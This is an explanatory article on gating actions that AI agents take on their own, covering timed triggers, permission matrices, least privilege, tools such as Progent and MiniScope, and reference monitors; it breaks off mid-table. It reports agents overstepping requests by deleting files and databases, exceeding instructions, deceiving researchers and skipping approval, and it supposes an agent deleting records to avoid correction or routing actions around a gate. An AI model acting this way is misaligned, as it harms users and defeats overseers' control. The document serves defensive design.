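# Gating the actions that AI systems take on their own initiative

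## What a self-initiated action is and what a gate does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a command line, that chooses its actions step by step. Most agents start work when somebody types a request and stop once they have answered it, but some now also act without being asked. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covers agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Gating means holding an agent's proposed actions at a checkpoint, called the gate, until an observer allows or refuses them. The observer is separate from the agent and may be a fixed rule, a second model or a person.

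### The agent loop

Agents of this kind run in a simple loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the instructions and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

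Gating relies on the fact that a tool call is only text until the harness executes it. A model that has written a command to delete a file has deleted nothing yet. For a moment the harness holds a written description of what is about to happen, and the gate goes there. (The description can be thin. A call that runs a script may name the script and reveal little about its effects.)

### Runs that no user started

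A self-initiated action is one that no user requested. Some come from runs that nobody prompted, which start when a timer goes off, a message arrives, or some other event occurs. The event that starts such a run is its trigger.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a well-documented timer called the heartbeat. As OpenClaw described it in July 2026, the harness starts a run every 30 minutes unless the owner chooses another interval or a certain type of login makes it hourly. The harness sends the model a short standard prompt telling it to read the file HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, follow it strictly, and not infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. The file is a checklist. A sample version has one entry for flagging urgent unread email every 30 minutes and another for scanning the calendar every two hours. The harness remembers when each entry last ran, puts only the due ones into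 the prompt, and skips the run if none is due or the file is empty. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

At the end of the run, the model either raises an alert or stays silent. To stay silent, it replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness removes so that the owner sees nothing. Nous Research's *Automation Blueprints*, a set of recipes for an agent called Hermes, uses the same method in a job that sorts new bug reports at 2 a.m. every day. An owner who receives no message can't conclude that the agent did nothing, because a heartbeat is a full agent turn and the model may have made any number of tool calls before replying. By default, OpenClaw also doesn't deliver any heartbeat messages to outside channels.

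A second problem with the design is that the harness sends the heartbeat prompt as a user message, where a person's request would normally appear. The harness flags the run internally, but an observer that treats user messages as evidence of permission could still mistake the timed prompt for a request from the owner.

OpenClaw has since changed its automations in version 2.0, which InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covered in September. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* now treats scheduled checks as ordinary automation jobs, each with its own schedule and prompt. The basic arrangement is still a timer and stored instructions.

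Outside events can also trigger runs, as timers do. An outside service can start an OpenClaw run by sending an authenticated web request, and when somebody opens a proposed code change, one Hermes recipe reviews it and posts a comment on it directly. Since no user is present to approve anything, such runs rely on a standing grant, which is permission that somebody gave in advance. In OpenClaw, text files called standing orders give the agent "permanent operating authority" over defined programs, and the harness loads them into every session.

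### A small firm's assistant

In a hypothetical small firm with a few employees and one shared inbox, an AI assistant wakes every 30 minutes, reads the new mail and deals with what it can. It can draft or send replies, issue refunds, move appointments and delete files, all ordinary abilities for an agent with access to office software. Many of its 48 daily runs end with nothing to do, and reading a message or saving a draft in its own workspace affects nobody else. A gate only has to deal with the 30 or so actions a day that change something outside that workspace, such as emailing a customer, sending money from the account or deleting a file from the shared drive.

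### Unrequested steps inside a requested task

An action can also be self-initiated in a run that a person started, when the agent does what was asked and something else besides. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using harmless requests to coding agents. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder with five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four products in the study's example deleted the backup too, and a test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have passed them.

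The study defines an overeager operation $op$ formally. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, $\Sigma$ the state of the environment, and $R_{\text{sensitive}}$ a list, fixed beforehand, of places that hold sensitive data. Then

$$\text{Overeager}(op) \equiv op \notin A \,\land\, \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \,\lor\, \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right).$$

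A self-initiated action is an operation outside the authorized set that either changes something or reads something sensitive. Intentions that the agent never carries out do not count, and neither does reading data that isn't sensitive. The definition suits a gate because it depends on what the agent does, not on its motives. The word "implicitly" in the description of $A$ makes the definition hard to apply. Users seldom list what is off limits, so the agent and any observer have to guess.

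A paired test in the same study shows how much depends on the guess. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt contained a paragraph stating the permitted scope, and in 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed that paragraph and changed nothing else. The agent was much better at respecting a written boundary than at working one out. This matters for the firm's assistant, whose instructions may be a few lines that an employee wrote months ago without today's emails in mind.

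*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, ran 20 pairings of harness and model through 10,000 harmless tasks and recorded overeager behavior in 19.51% of them. The method deliberately steered runs toward the scenarios that most often caused trouble, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The comparison between pairings is more useful. The choice of harness accounted for 56% of the variation in rates and the choice of model for 21%, and the earlier study also found that the harness mattered most. However, the two studies had different results for which harness is safe. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates in the first study (0.2% to 4.5%) but the highest rate in the second (57.2%) when paired with one particular model. A firm would be unwise to choose a harness based on either ranking.

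### Initiative, welcome and unwelcome

Unrequested work is often the reason for having such an agent. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behavior meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". In this scheme, the search for useful work can start from a user's ongoing request, an outside event, or a review the agent does on its own, which is roughly what a heartbeat is. At every step, the agent has the option of doing nothing.

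They also separate three depths of intervention. An agent can prepare material without showing it to anyone, suggest something for review, or execute an action without further confirmation. For the firm's assistant, looking up an order is preparing, showing an employee a draft reply is suggesting, and sending the reply is executing. A gate matters most for executing. In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after an agent chose the wrong depth just once, even when the outcome was correct, and that good behavior afterwards did not necessarily restore it. The participants responded to scenarios, so the size of the effect in a real office is uncertain. Still, people seem to judge whether an action was right separately from whether it was the agent's to take, and an observer has to do the same.

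*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) takes a model of where initiative should stop from research on human employees and applies it to AI agents. At the center are prescribed duties, where deviation is unwelcome. Around them is a zone of discretion, where initiative is useful because mistakes can still be corrected. Beyond that is overreach, which causes conflict and disruption even when the intentions are good. So far, only argument supports extending this model to software. Kaur and colleagues add that early, decisive action can change the situation so that nobody later notices the agent had misunderstood it. For example, if an assistant deletes a file because it looks like a duplicate, it also deletes the evidence that the file was not one. This is a reason to check before the action and not only afterwards.

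### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of a gate for its coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. A customer complains about a late delivery, and the assistant issues a full refund that no one at the firm offered.
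- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what its action will affect. The assistant clears out a folder it takes for its own, and the folder turns out to belong to the whole office.
- **Prompt injection.** The agent wrongly treats text in a file, page or message as an instruction. Anyone can write to a shared inbox, so the assistant reads strangers' words all day.
- **Goals of its own.** The agent pursues something that neither the user nor the owner wants. The assistant might delete records of its past errors to avoid correction.

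Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to tell apart in practice. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the task with the most similar name. The agent took liberties with a vague request, but it may also have mistaken that task for the user's. In another incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and in a third, an agent copied an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. Anthropic attributes both of these to overeagerness. It tuned its gate mainly to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

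Around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote of models having goals of their own that "we don't currently see this in practice". That statement was about Anthropic's own models, and later news about another developer makes the fourth reason harder to set aside. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. All of that could be overeagerness in a more capable system. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Deception fits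 the first three reasons less well, but it does not prove a separate goal, because a model can also deceive in order to finish a task that somebody gave it.

A gate does not have to determine why the assistant attempted the refund. The refund is unauthorized whether the assistant was being generous or obeying a stranger's email, and in both cases the harness does not carry it out. The reason matters more for what the observer can believe, since an agent influenced by an injected instruction may still give a sensible explanation for its actions.

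### What the observer can decide

When a tool call reaches the gate, the observer chooses one of four outcomes. It can allow the action, and the harness executes it immediately. It can allow the action and log it for later review, as the firm might do with routine appointment confirmations. It can hold the action until a person responds. Or it can block the action.

A block doesn't have to end the run. Anthropic's gate returns the refusal to the model as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, and the loop continues. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and turns to a person, a step called escalation. If the run has no person attached, the harness ends it. Triggered runs often have no person attached, so for the firm's assistant "hold for a person" means waiting until an employee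 next looks, perhaps on Monday morning.

The agent's access rights (what it is technically able to read, change, send or spend) limit what it can attempt, and the gate rules only on what it does attempt.

### Two ways to be wrong

An observer's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Anthropic reports these as the false-negative and false-positive rates. When an observer holds an action for a person to decide on, the hold counts as a stop by the observer, and the person's decisions have their own error rates.

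Suppose the firm goes back over 100 days, or 3,000 outward actions, and judges that 50 of them should have been stopped. The counts might look like this:

| | Let through | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be stopped | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 2,891 | 59 | 2,950 |
| Total | 2,901 | 99 | 3,000 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-block rate is 59 out of 2,950, or 2%. Each rate uses the total of its own row as the denominator, and mixing up the denominators gives misleading results. The observer's overall accuracy is high, at 97.7% (2,931 of 3,000 actions), but an observer that allowed every action would have scored 98.3%.

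Because bad actions are rare, even a low false-block rate produces many false alarms. Of the 99 stops, 59 were mistakes. An employee who reviews them will find most of them pointless and is likely to check the other 40 less carefully. One bad action still gets through every ten days on average, and the table doesn't show whether it was a clumsy email or a refund of several thousand dollars.

Assigning an action to a row takes judgment. *Overeager Coding Agents* defined the authorized scope of every task in writing beforehand, and a second labelling of 50 samples reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An office with no written scope will probably see more disagreement about which actions belong in the top row.

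An observer can avoid all misses by blocking everything, which leaves the firm with an assistant that does nothing, or avoid all false blocks by allowing everything, which makes the observer useless. A useful observer falls between these extremes, and making it stricter usually lowers the miss rate but causes more false blocks.

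## Setting what the agent may reach

Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies usually give an agent one fixed set of credentials that covers every tool its role might need. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't hold, so removing one also protects against errors that an observer would have missed.

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* gives an example from July 2025. A coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased a live database of records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes, but the agent held a credential that reached both the development system and the live one. With a credential for the development system only, the same command would have failed.

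### The access matrix

The standard way to write down access rights comes from Lampson's *Protection* (1971). The model has a set of objects to protect, such as files, and a set of domains that can have access to them. The access matrix $A$ has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and the entry $A_{i,j}$ lists the rights of domain $i$ to object $j$, such as "read" and "write". An empty entry means no access.

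A domain is a context in which a program runs, so one program can have several domains. The small firm's assistant can therefore have one row for runs started by an employee's request and a shorter row for runs started by the timer.

The matrix also records who may change it. A domain with "owner" access to an object can give others rights to that object, and a domain with "control" over another domain can take rights away from it. Any other domain can pass on a right only if the right carries what Lampson calls a copy flag. He noted that without the flag, nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving away access to everything it could reach.

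The model leaves open how many rights to put in each entry. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the usual answer, the principle of least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. They also recommended that access be absent unless something grants it. A mistake in such a system usually shows up as a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions leaves an opening that can stay hidden for years. (Both principles assume complete mediation, meaning that no access bypasses the check.)

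### Lists, tickets and the confused deputy

Most entries in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it by column or by row. One method keeps each column with its object, as an access control list of who may use the object and how. The other keeps each row with its domain, as a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", and whoever presents it has access to the object it names.

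The difference matters when a program acts for somebody else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could update a file of usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

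The user had no right to access the billing file, and the compiler's code worked as intended. The problem was that the compiler had both its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a token that both names the output file and authorizes writing to it, and a user without access to the billing file would have no such token.

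The firm's assistant is a deputy of the same kind. The owner gives it the right to issue refunds, but whoever wrote the email supplies the order number. If the harness checks only whether the assistant may issue refunds, any sender can use it to refund any order. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that their default settings control which tools an agent can call but do not check whether the values in each call are authorized.

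A capability-style fix would have the harness look up the sender's orders and give the run access only to those. The harness must therefore know who the sender is. In Lampson's idealized message system, the system attaches the sender's identity to each message, and no process can forge it. The sender line of an ordinary email can be forged, so the firm should also restrict refunds to the card that paid for the order.

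### When nobody has asked

Many proposed systems work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the first set of rules from the request, assuming that the request is benign but that anything the agent reads later may not be. A run started by a timer has no user request, just a standard wake-up prompt, the stored instructions and the new mail. Of these, only the stored instructions come from somebody with the authority to permit anything, so the permissions have to come from the standing grant.

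The assistant can use information in an email, such as an order number, a complaint or a preferred appointment time, to choose among actions the owner has already permitted. But an email can't authorize new actions. If a sender writes that the owner has approved a larger refund, the permission matrix doesn't change, even if the email appears to come from the owner's address. The owner can log in to change the matrix.

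The drawback of a standing grant is that it has to cover any task that might arrive in the inbox. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, but one written for a single task is too narrow for the others. The firm can narrow the grant somewhat by having the trigger determine which part of it a run can use. For example, a run that checks tomorrow's calendar doesn't need permission to issue refunds, and a run that answers one customer doesn't need access to other customers' orders.

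A standing grant must also specify what happens when the assistant needs more access than it has. Under the UT Austin lecture's rule, an operator's absence never counts as permission, so the action waits or fails.

### An identity of its own

The quickest way to set up the assistant is to log it in as the owner. It can then reach everything the owner can, including the bank account, the personnel files and the settings page. The services record its actions as the owner's, and the owner can't revoke its access without changing a password. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and minimal roles can read or change more sensitive data than anyone intended, and that a misconfigured permission can do more damage when one workflow spans several systems.

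The alternative is to give the assistant its own identity and a token, a credential separate from anyone's password. Under OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, the token comes with scopes, each permitting a kind of operation such as reading mail. In authenticated delegation, the token also identifies the assistant and the person it acts for, so a service can distinguish the owner from the assistant. The owner can set an expiry date for the token and can revoke it without losing their own access.

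Scopes are coarse, however. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can permit initiating transfers in general but can't limit that permission to a particular sum and payee. Its alternative, PAuth, derives permission for specific operations from the wording of the task. In the paper's tests, PAuth admitted every benign task and blocked every adversarial call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that the derivation can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended. The firm's assistant also poses a simpler problem, because a triggered run has no task wording from a user.

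Expiry matters because an agent can keep a right after the need for it has ended. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal over the life of a grant. The assistant might issue every refund properly in December and still hold the refund right in June, when nobody needs it. A token that lasts for one run avoids this because the harness has to obtain a new one every 30 minutes and can't do so after the owner withdraws the grant.

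Revoking access in the middle of a run is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder described this dilemma for files. Letting a user finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting off access at once may disrupt the work. An assistant that loses its token after issuing a refund but before emailing the customer leaves the job half done. For a firm of this size, a half-done job is usually easier to repair than further actions by an agent the owner no longer trusts.

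### Rights that may only shrink

An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its work. Let $R(a)$ be the rights of the parent and $R(s)$ those of the sub-agent. A safe design requires

$$R(s) \subseteq R(a).$$

The parent tells the sub-agent what to do, so together they can reach everything in $R(a) \cup R(s)$. If the sub-agent may delete files and the parent may not, the parent can still get files deleted by asking the sub-agent to do it. If every delegation satisfies $R(s) \subseteq R(a)$, no agent further down the chain has a right that the first one lacked. A sub-agent's token should also expire no later than its parent's.

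*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets a stricter standard, under which a sub-agent gets only the authority its subtask needs, even if its parent has more. In CapScope, a design from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software around the agent sets an upper limit on authority for the whole task, and sub-agents derive their authority from it. The software sets this limit before any file contents or tool results are available, so text from those sources can't influence it.

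Reducing each sub-agent's rights does not stop sub-agents from combining the rights they have. Lampson noted that his rules can't prevent a subordinate domain from cooperating with a third domain. For example, if one sub-agent can read customer records and another can post to the web, together they can publish the records, although neither could do so alone.

The assistant must also have no right to change its own permissions, schedule or log. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the point about permissions by asking whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An agent that can edit its own row of the matrix effectively has every right it could add to that row.

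This is easy to get wrong with agents that keep their instructions in ordinary text files, as OpenClaw does with its standing orders. If such an agent can write to the folder that holds them, an injected instruction can become part of the standing grant and return at every later run. An agent that controls its schedule could run every minute instead of every 30, or start a job after the owner thinks it has stopped. An agent that controls its log could remove the evidence the firm needs to calculate a miss rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample list of OAuth scopes in which only a human administrator has the scope for modifying an agent's configuration.

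### The firm's matrix

The table below shows the firm's full matrix, with objects down the side and domains across the top so that it fits on a page. An asterisk is a copy flag, and "via gate" marks calls that go to the observer first.

| Object | Owner | Employee | Assistant, triggered run | Drafting sub-agent | Email sender | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inbox | read, delete | read, delete | read* | read one thread | deliver | – |
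| Outgoing mail | send | send | reply, via gate | – | – | – |
| Customer orders | read, change | read, change | read* the sender's orders | read one order | – | – |
| Refunds | issue | issue | up to $50 to the original card, via gate | – | – | – |
| Appointments | read, change | read, change | read; move, via gate | – | – | – |
| Shared drive | read, write, delete | read, write, delete | read; delete in the intake folder, via gate | – | – | – |
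| Assistant's workspace | read, delete | read | read, write* | write one draft | – | – |
| Service tokens | issue, revoke | – | – | – | – | use |
| Standing grant and permissions | read, change | read | read | – | – | read |
| Schedule and triggers | read, change | read, pause | read | – | – | read |
| Log | read | read | – | – | – | append |

The sender can only deliver a message. Each of the sub-agent's rights is a narrower version of a right that the assistant holds with a copy flag, and the sub-agent can't pass its rights on. Nobody, including the owner, can rewrite the log. The assistant never sees a token because the harness uses the tokens on its behalf.

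Several of the assistant's entries limit values as well as actions. The refund entry caps the amount at $50 and restricts where the money can go, because permission to "issue refunds" alone would let a single mistaken call send several thousand dollars to a stranger. The $50 limit is a guess about what the job needs. If most legitimate refunds turn out to be $80, the owner will have to raise the limit or handle those refunds personally.

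### How existing systems set permissions

A firm would not normally build all this from scratch. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users have their own permission policies, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They sorted the systems by how users specify a policy, how the system derives internal rules from that policy, and how it enforces those rules.

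For specification, six of the proposals accept plain language, five offer a fixed menu in the style of a phone's "always", "once" or "never", and five ask the user for nothing. The rest use security labels, structured rules or program code. For derivation, nine use the user's policy exactly as written, while seven have a model predict a policy from the request or context. For enforcement, twelve rely on ordinary software that gives the same answer every time, and others rely on a model's judgment or on code that a model writes. (Some systems fall into more than one group.)

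Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, a policy with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement. None of the 21 has all three, and none has a formal proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. For a standing grant, the lack of a clear way to do this may be the most serious gap, because the grant remains in force for months.

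The commercial agents do better on changing permissions, but with exceptions. Once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the survey found no way to withdraw that access inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it when reopened. In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting did not always make the chatbot ask first. It created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date, but they give an owner reason to test a revocation before relying on it.

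The survey covered an August 2025 version of Progent, in which users write the rules. In the current version a model writes them, which would seem to give Progent all three qualities by the survey's criteria. But the model saves the user effort by reading the user's request, and a triggered run has no such request.

### Progent's rules

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. For the firm, a rule might allow refunds of at most 50. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks the "forbid" rules for that tool, then the "allow" rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches. No model is involved in this check. If the call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

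A model does take part in writing the policy and revising it during the run. An injected instruction could mislead that model into proposing looser rules, so Shi and colleagues restrict what a revision can do. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, which is software that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks whether any call satisfies the revised policy $P'$ but not the current policy $P$. If one does, the revision expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

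On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The simulated approver in that test accepted every expansion, and the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so approval took little work. At 3 a.m. the firm has no approver, so the sensible setting is to refuse all expansions. Progent also supports fixed policies that apply to every task, which suit a standing grant. A call that these policies forbid stays forbidden whatever the model writes.

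Progent can't stop harm done through calls that its rules permit. If the rules allow a $50 refund, the call goes through even when the customer doesn't deserve one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

### MiniScope's search

Progent has a model judge how much access a task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate it instead. MiniScope starts with the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, and records which tool calls each scope permits. It treats a scope that permits more calls as broader and more sensitive. Given the calls that a task requires, it then searches for the least sensitive set of scopes that covers them. In its simplest form, such a search is the integer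 program

$$\min \sum_s c_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \ni t} x_s \geq 1 \text{ for every required call } t, \quad x_s \in \{0,1\},$$

where $x_s$ is 1 if the agent gets scope $s$, and $c_s$ is the cost assigned to that scope. Suppose the assistant has to read messages and save drafts. A reading scope permits 3 kinds of call, a drafting scope 4, and a full mailbox scope 12. With those numbers as costs, the two narrow scopes together cost 7 and the full scope costs 12, so the assistant gets the narrow pair and can't delete mail.

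When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. Their search also showed that six existing connectors (ready-made links between assistants and services) requested more access than they needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

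MiniScope asks the user whenever a task needs a new permission. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user, which is impractical for an assistant that works alone at night. The firm could still run the search once, on a list of the assistant's routine jobs, when the owner writes the standing grant. The result may not be the only good answer, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's description does not discuss whether the optimum is unique. Two sets of permissions can each be sufficient for the jobs and each contain a permission that the other lacks, and the owner then has to decide which of those permissions is more dangerous.

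### Privilege that defenses leave open

A low attack rate does not prove that permissions are tight, because the agent may never have tried the calls that the defense would have let through. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested permissions directly by generating calls that each of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks does not need and checking whether the defense would allow them. For example, one task involves updating a rent payment. Changing a different payment uses the same tool with different values, so a defense that checks only tool names has to treat both calls alike.

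Their measure, over-privilege leakage, weights each unnecessary call $c$ by its potential harm $w(c)$:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total } w(c) \text{ of the unnecessary calls that the defense allows}}{\text{total } w(c) \text{ of all the unnecessary calls}}.$$

A reversible action has a weight of 1 if it affects only the user and 3 if it affects someone else. An irreversible action has a weight of 9 if it affects only the user and 27 if it involves other people or money. If a defense allows 10 of 20 harmless reads and 1 of 4 payments, its leakage is $(10 + 27)/(20 + 108)$, or about 0.29.

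Sharma and colleagues tested Progent and four other defenses. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict the user's decision on each call, CaMeL tracks where the values in a call came from, and AC4A uses a model to write an access policy once per task. The fourth is Claude Code's auto mode. In the results below, every defense used Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The last two rows are reference points, one using a list of permitted tool names and the other a list of exact permitted calls taken from the correct solutions.

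| Defense | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96.1% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70.0% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90.2% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 71.5% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.301 | not measured | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| Tool names only | 0.355 | 100% | – |
| Exact calls | 0.002 | 91% | – |

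Limiting the assistant to the right tools still leaves open about a third of the harm-weighted privilege it doesn't need, which is a reason to include sums, recipients and folders in the firm's matrix. Permissions can be tightened without losing much useful work. Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, but agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher under Progent. Auto mode's leakage is high partly because it is designed to block dangerous calls, not to limit each task to the minimum privilege it needs.

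The ranking of the first four is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap and repeated runs of the same defense gave different results. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark a call as necessary or unnecessary, and the rest depend on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. They also found that AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defense, so Progent's earlier reduction from 39.9% may be weak evidence about current models. All 97 tasks begin with a user's request, and a defense that has to work from a standing grant would probably leave more access open.

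## Placing the gate so that no action goes around it

Even tight access rights leave an agent some room to do harm, and a gate can prevent that harm only if the action reaches it. Suppose the firm's assistant has an email tool that waits for approval, but also a command line and a copy of the mail password. The assistant can then send mail from the command line without any observer seeing it.

### The reference monitor

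Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer securely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for this. The panel assumed a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. Keeping outsiders away doesn't help against such a user, so the control has to be where programs run. An AI agent is in a similar position, since it has legitimate access and can write its own programs.

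The central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson gives three requirements for a mechanism that implements it:

- Every access goes through the mechanism.
- No program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so some accesses went around it. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it. Anderson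 concludes from the first requirement that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to be as tamper-proof and verifiable as the rest.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles rely on complete mediation, which is another name for the first requirement. They extend it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance in their original text, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *CSE 127* for a computer security course. They also advise being suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. An "always allow" button in an agent's permission prompt creates such a result.

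### The requirements applied to an agent

To meet the first requirement, the designer has to list every way the agent can affect the world. These include tool calls, the scripts they start, sub-agents, jobs the agent schedules for later, and any credentials in files it can read. The UT Austin lecture gives the example of a program that sends grades directly to Canvas, an online course platform. The harness's permission rules don't apply to the program because it isn't making a tool call.

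Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as of November 2026, shows how a harness can close some of these gaps. A sub-agent's actions go through the same checks as its parent's, even if the sub-agent's own definition specifies looser ones. If other software changes a call after the review, Claude Code can refuse it, because the observer reviewed a different call. If Anthropic's server is doing the review and returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

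Programs that run unattended get no permission prompt unless somebody builds one, because prompts belong to interactive sessions. In current versions of Claude Code, a non-interactive run starts by default in a mode that denies every call needing approval, unless the owner has supplied a rule or a program that approves it. In Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, the harness ended an unattended run after repeated refusals. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working after repeated refusals, though the refused actions don't run. An owner who wants the run to stop has to arrange that separately.

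The requirement about tampering covers the gate's code, rules and settings. Claude Code has a list of protected paths that includes its own configuration and the files a shell loads at startup. A general permission to edit files doesn't apply to these paths. But in auto mode, a second model decides on most writes to them, so the protection is only as reliable as that model.

The size requirement is the hardest to meet. A rule that caps refunds at $50 takes a few lines of code and is easy to test at $49, $50 and $51, but nobody can test a language model on every input it might receive. Trouble-free use is a poor substitute for testing because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, ordinary users seldom attempt improper access and so don't discover the openings. A month without incidents at the firm is therefore weak evidence that there is no way around the gate.

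A practical answer is to separate enforcing from judging. The model only supplies verdicts, while a small program holds the service tokens and executes a call only if it receives a verdict of "allow". People can verify that program to something like Anderson's standard, but the firm has to measure how often the model's verdicts are wrong.

### Five positions for a check

| Position | What the check can see | What it misses |
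|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | Everything, since the model may not comply |
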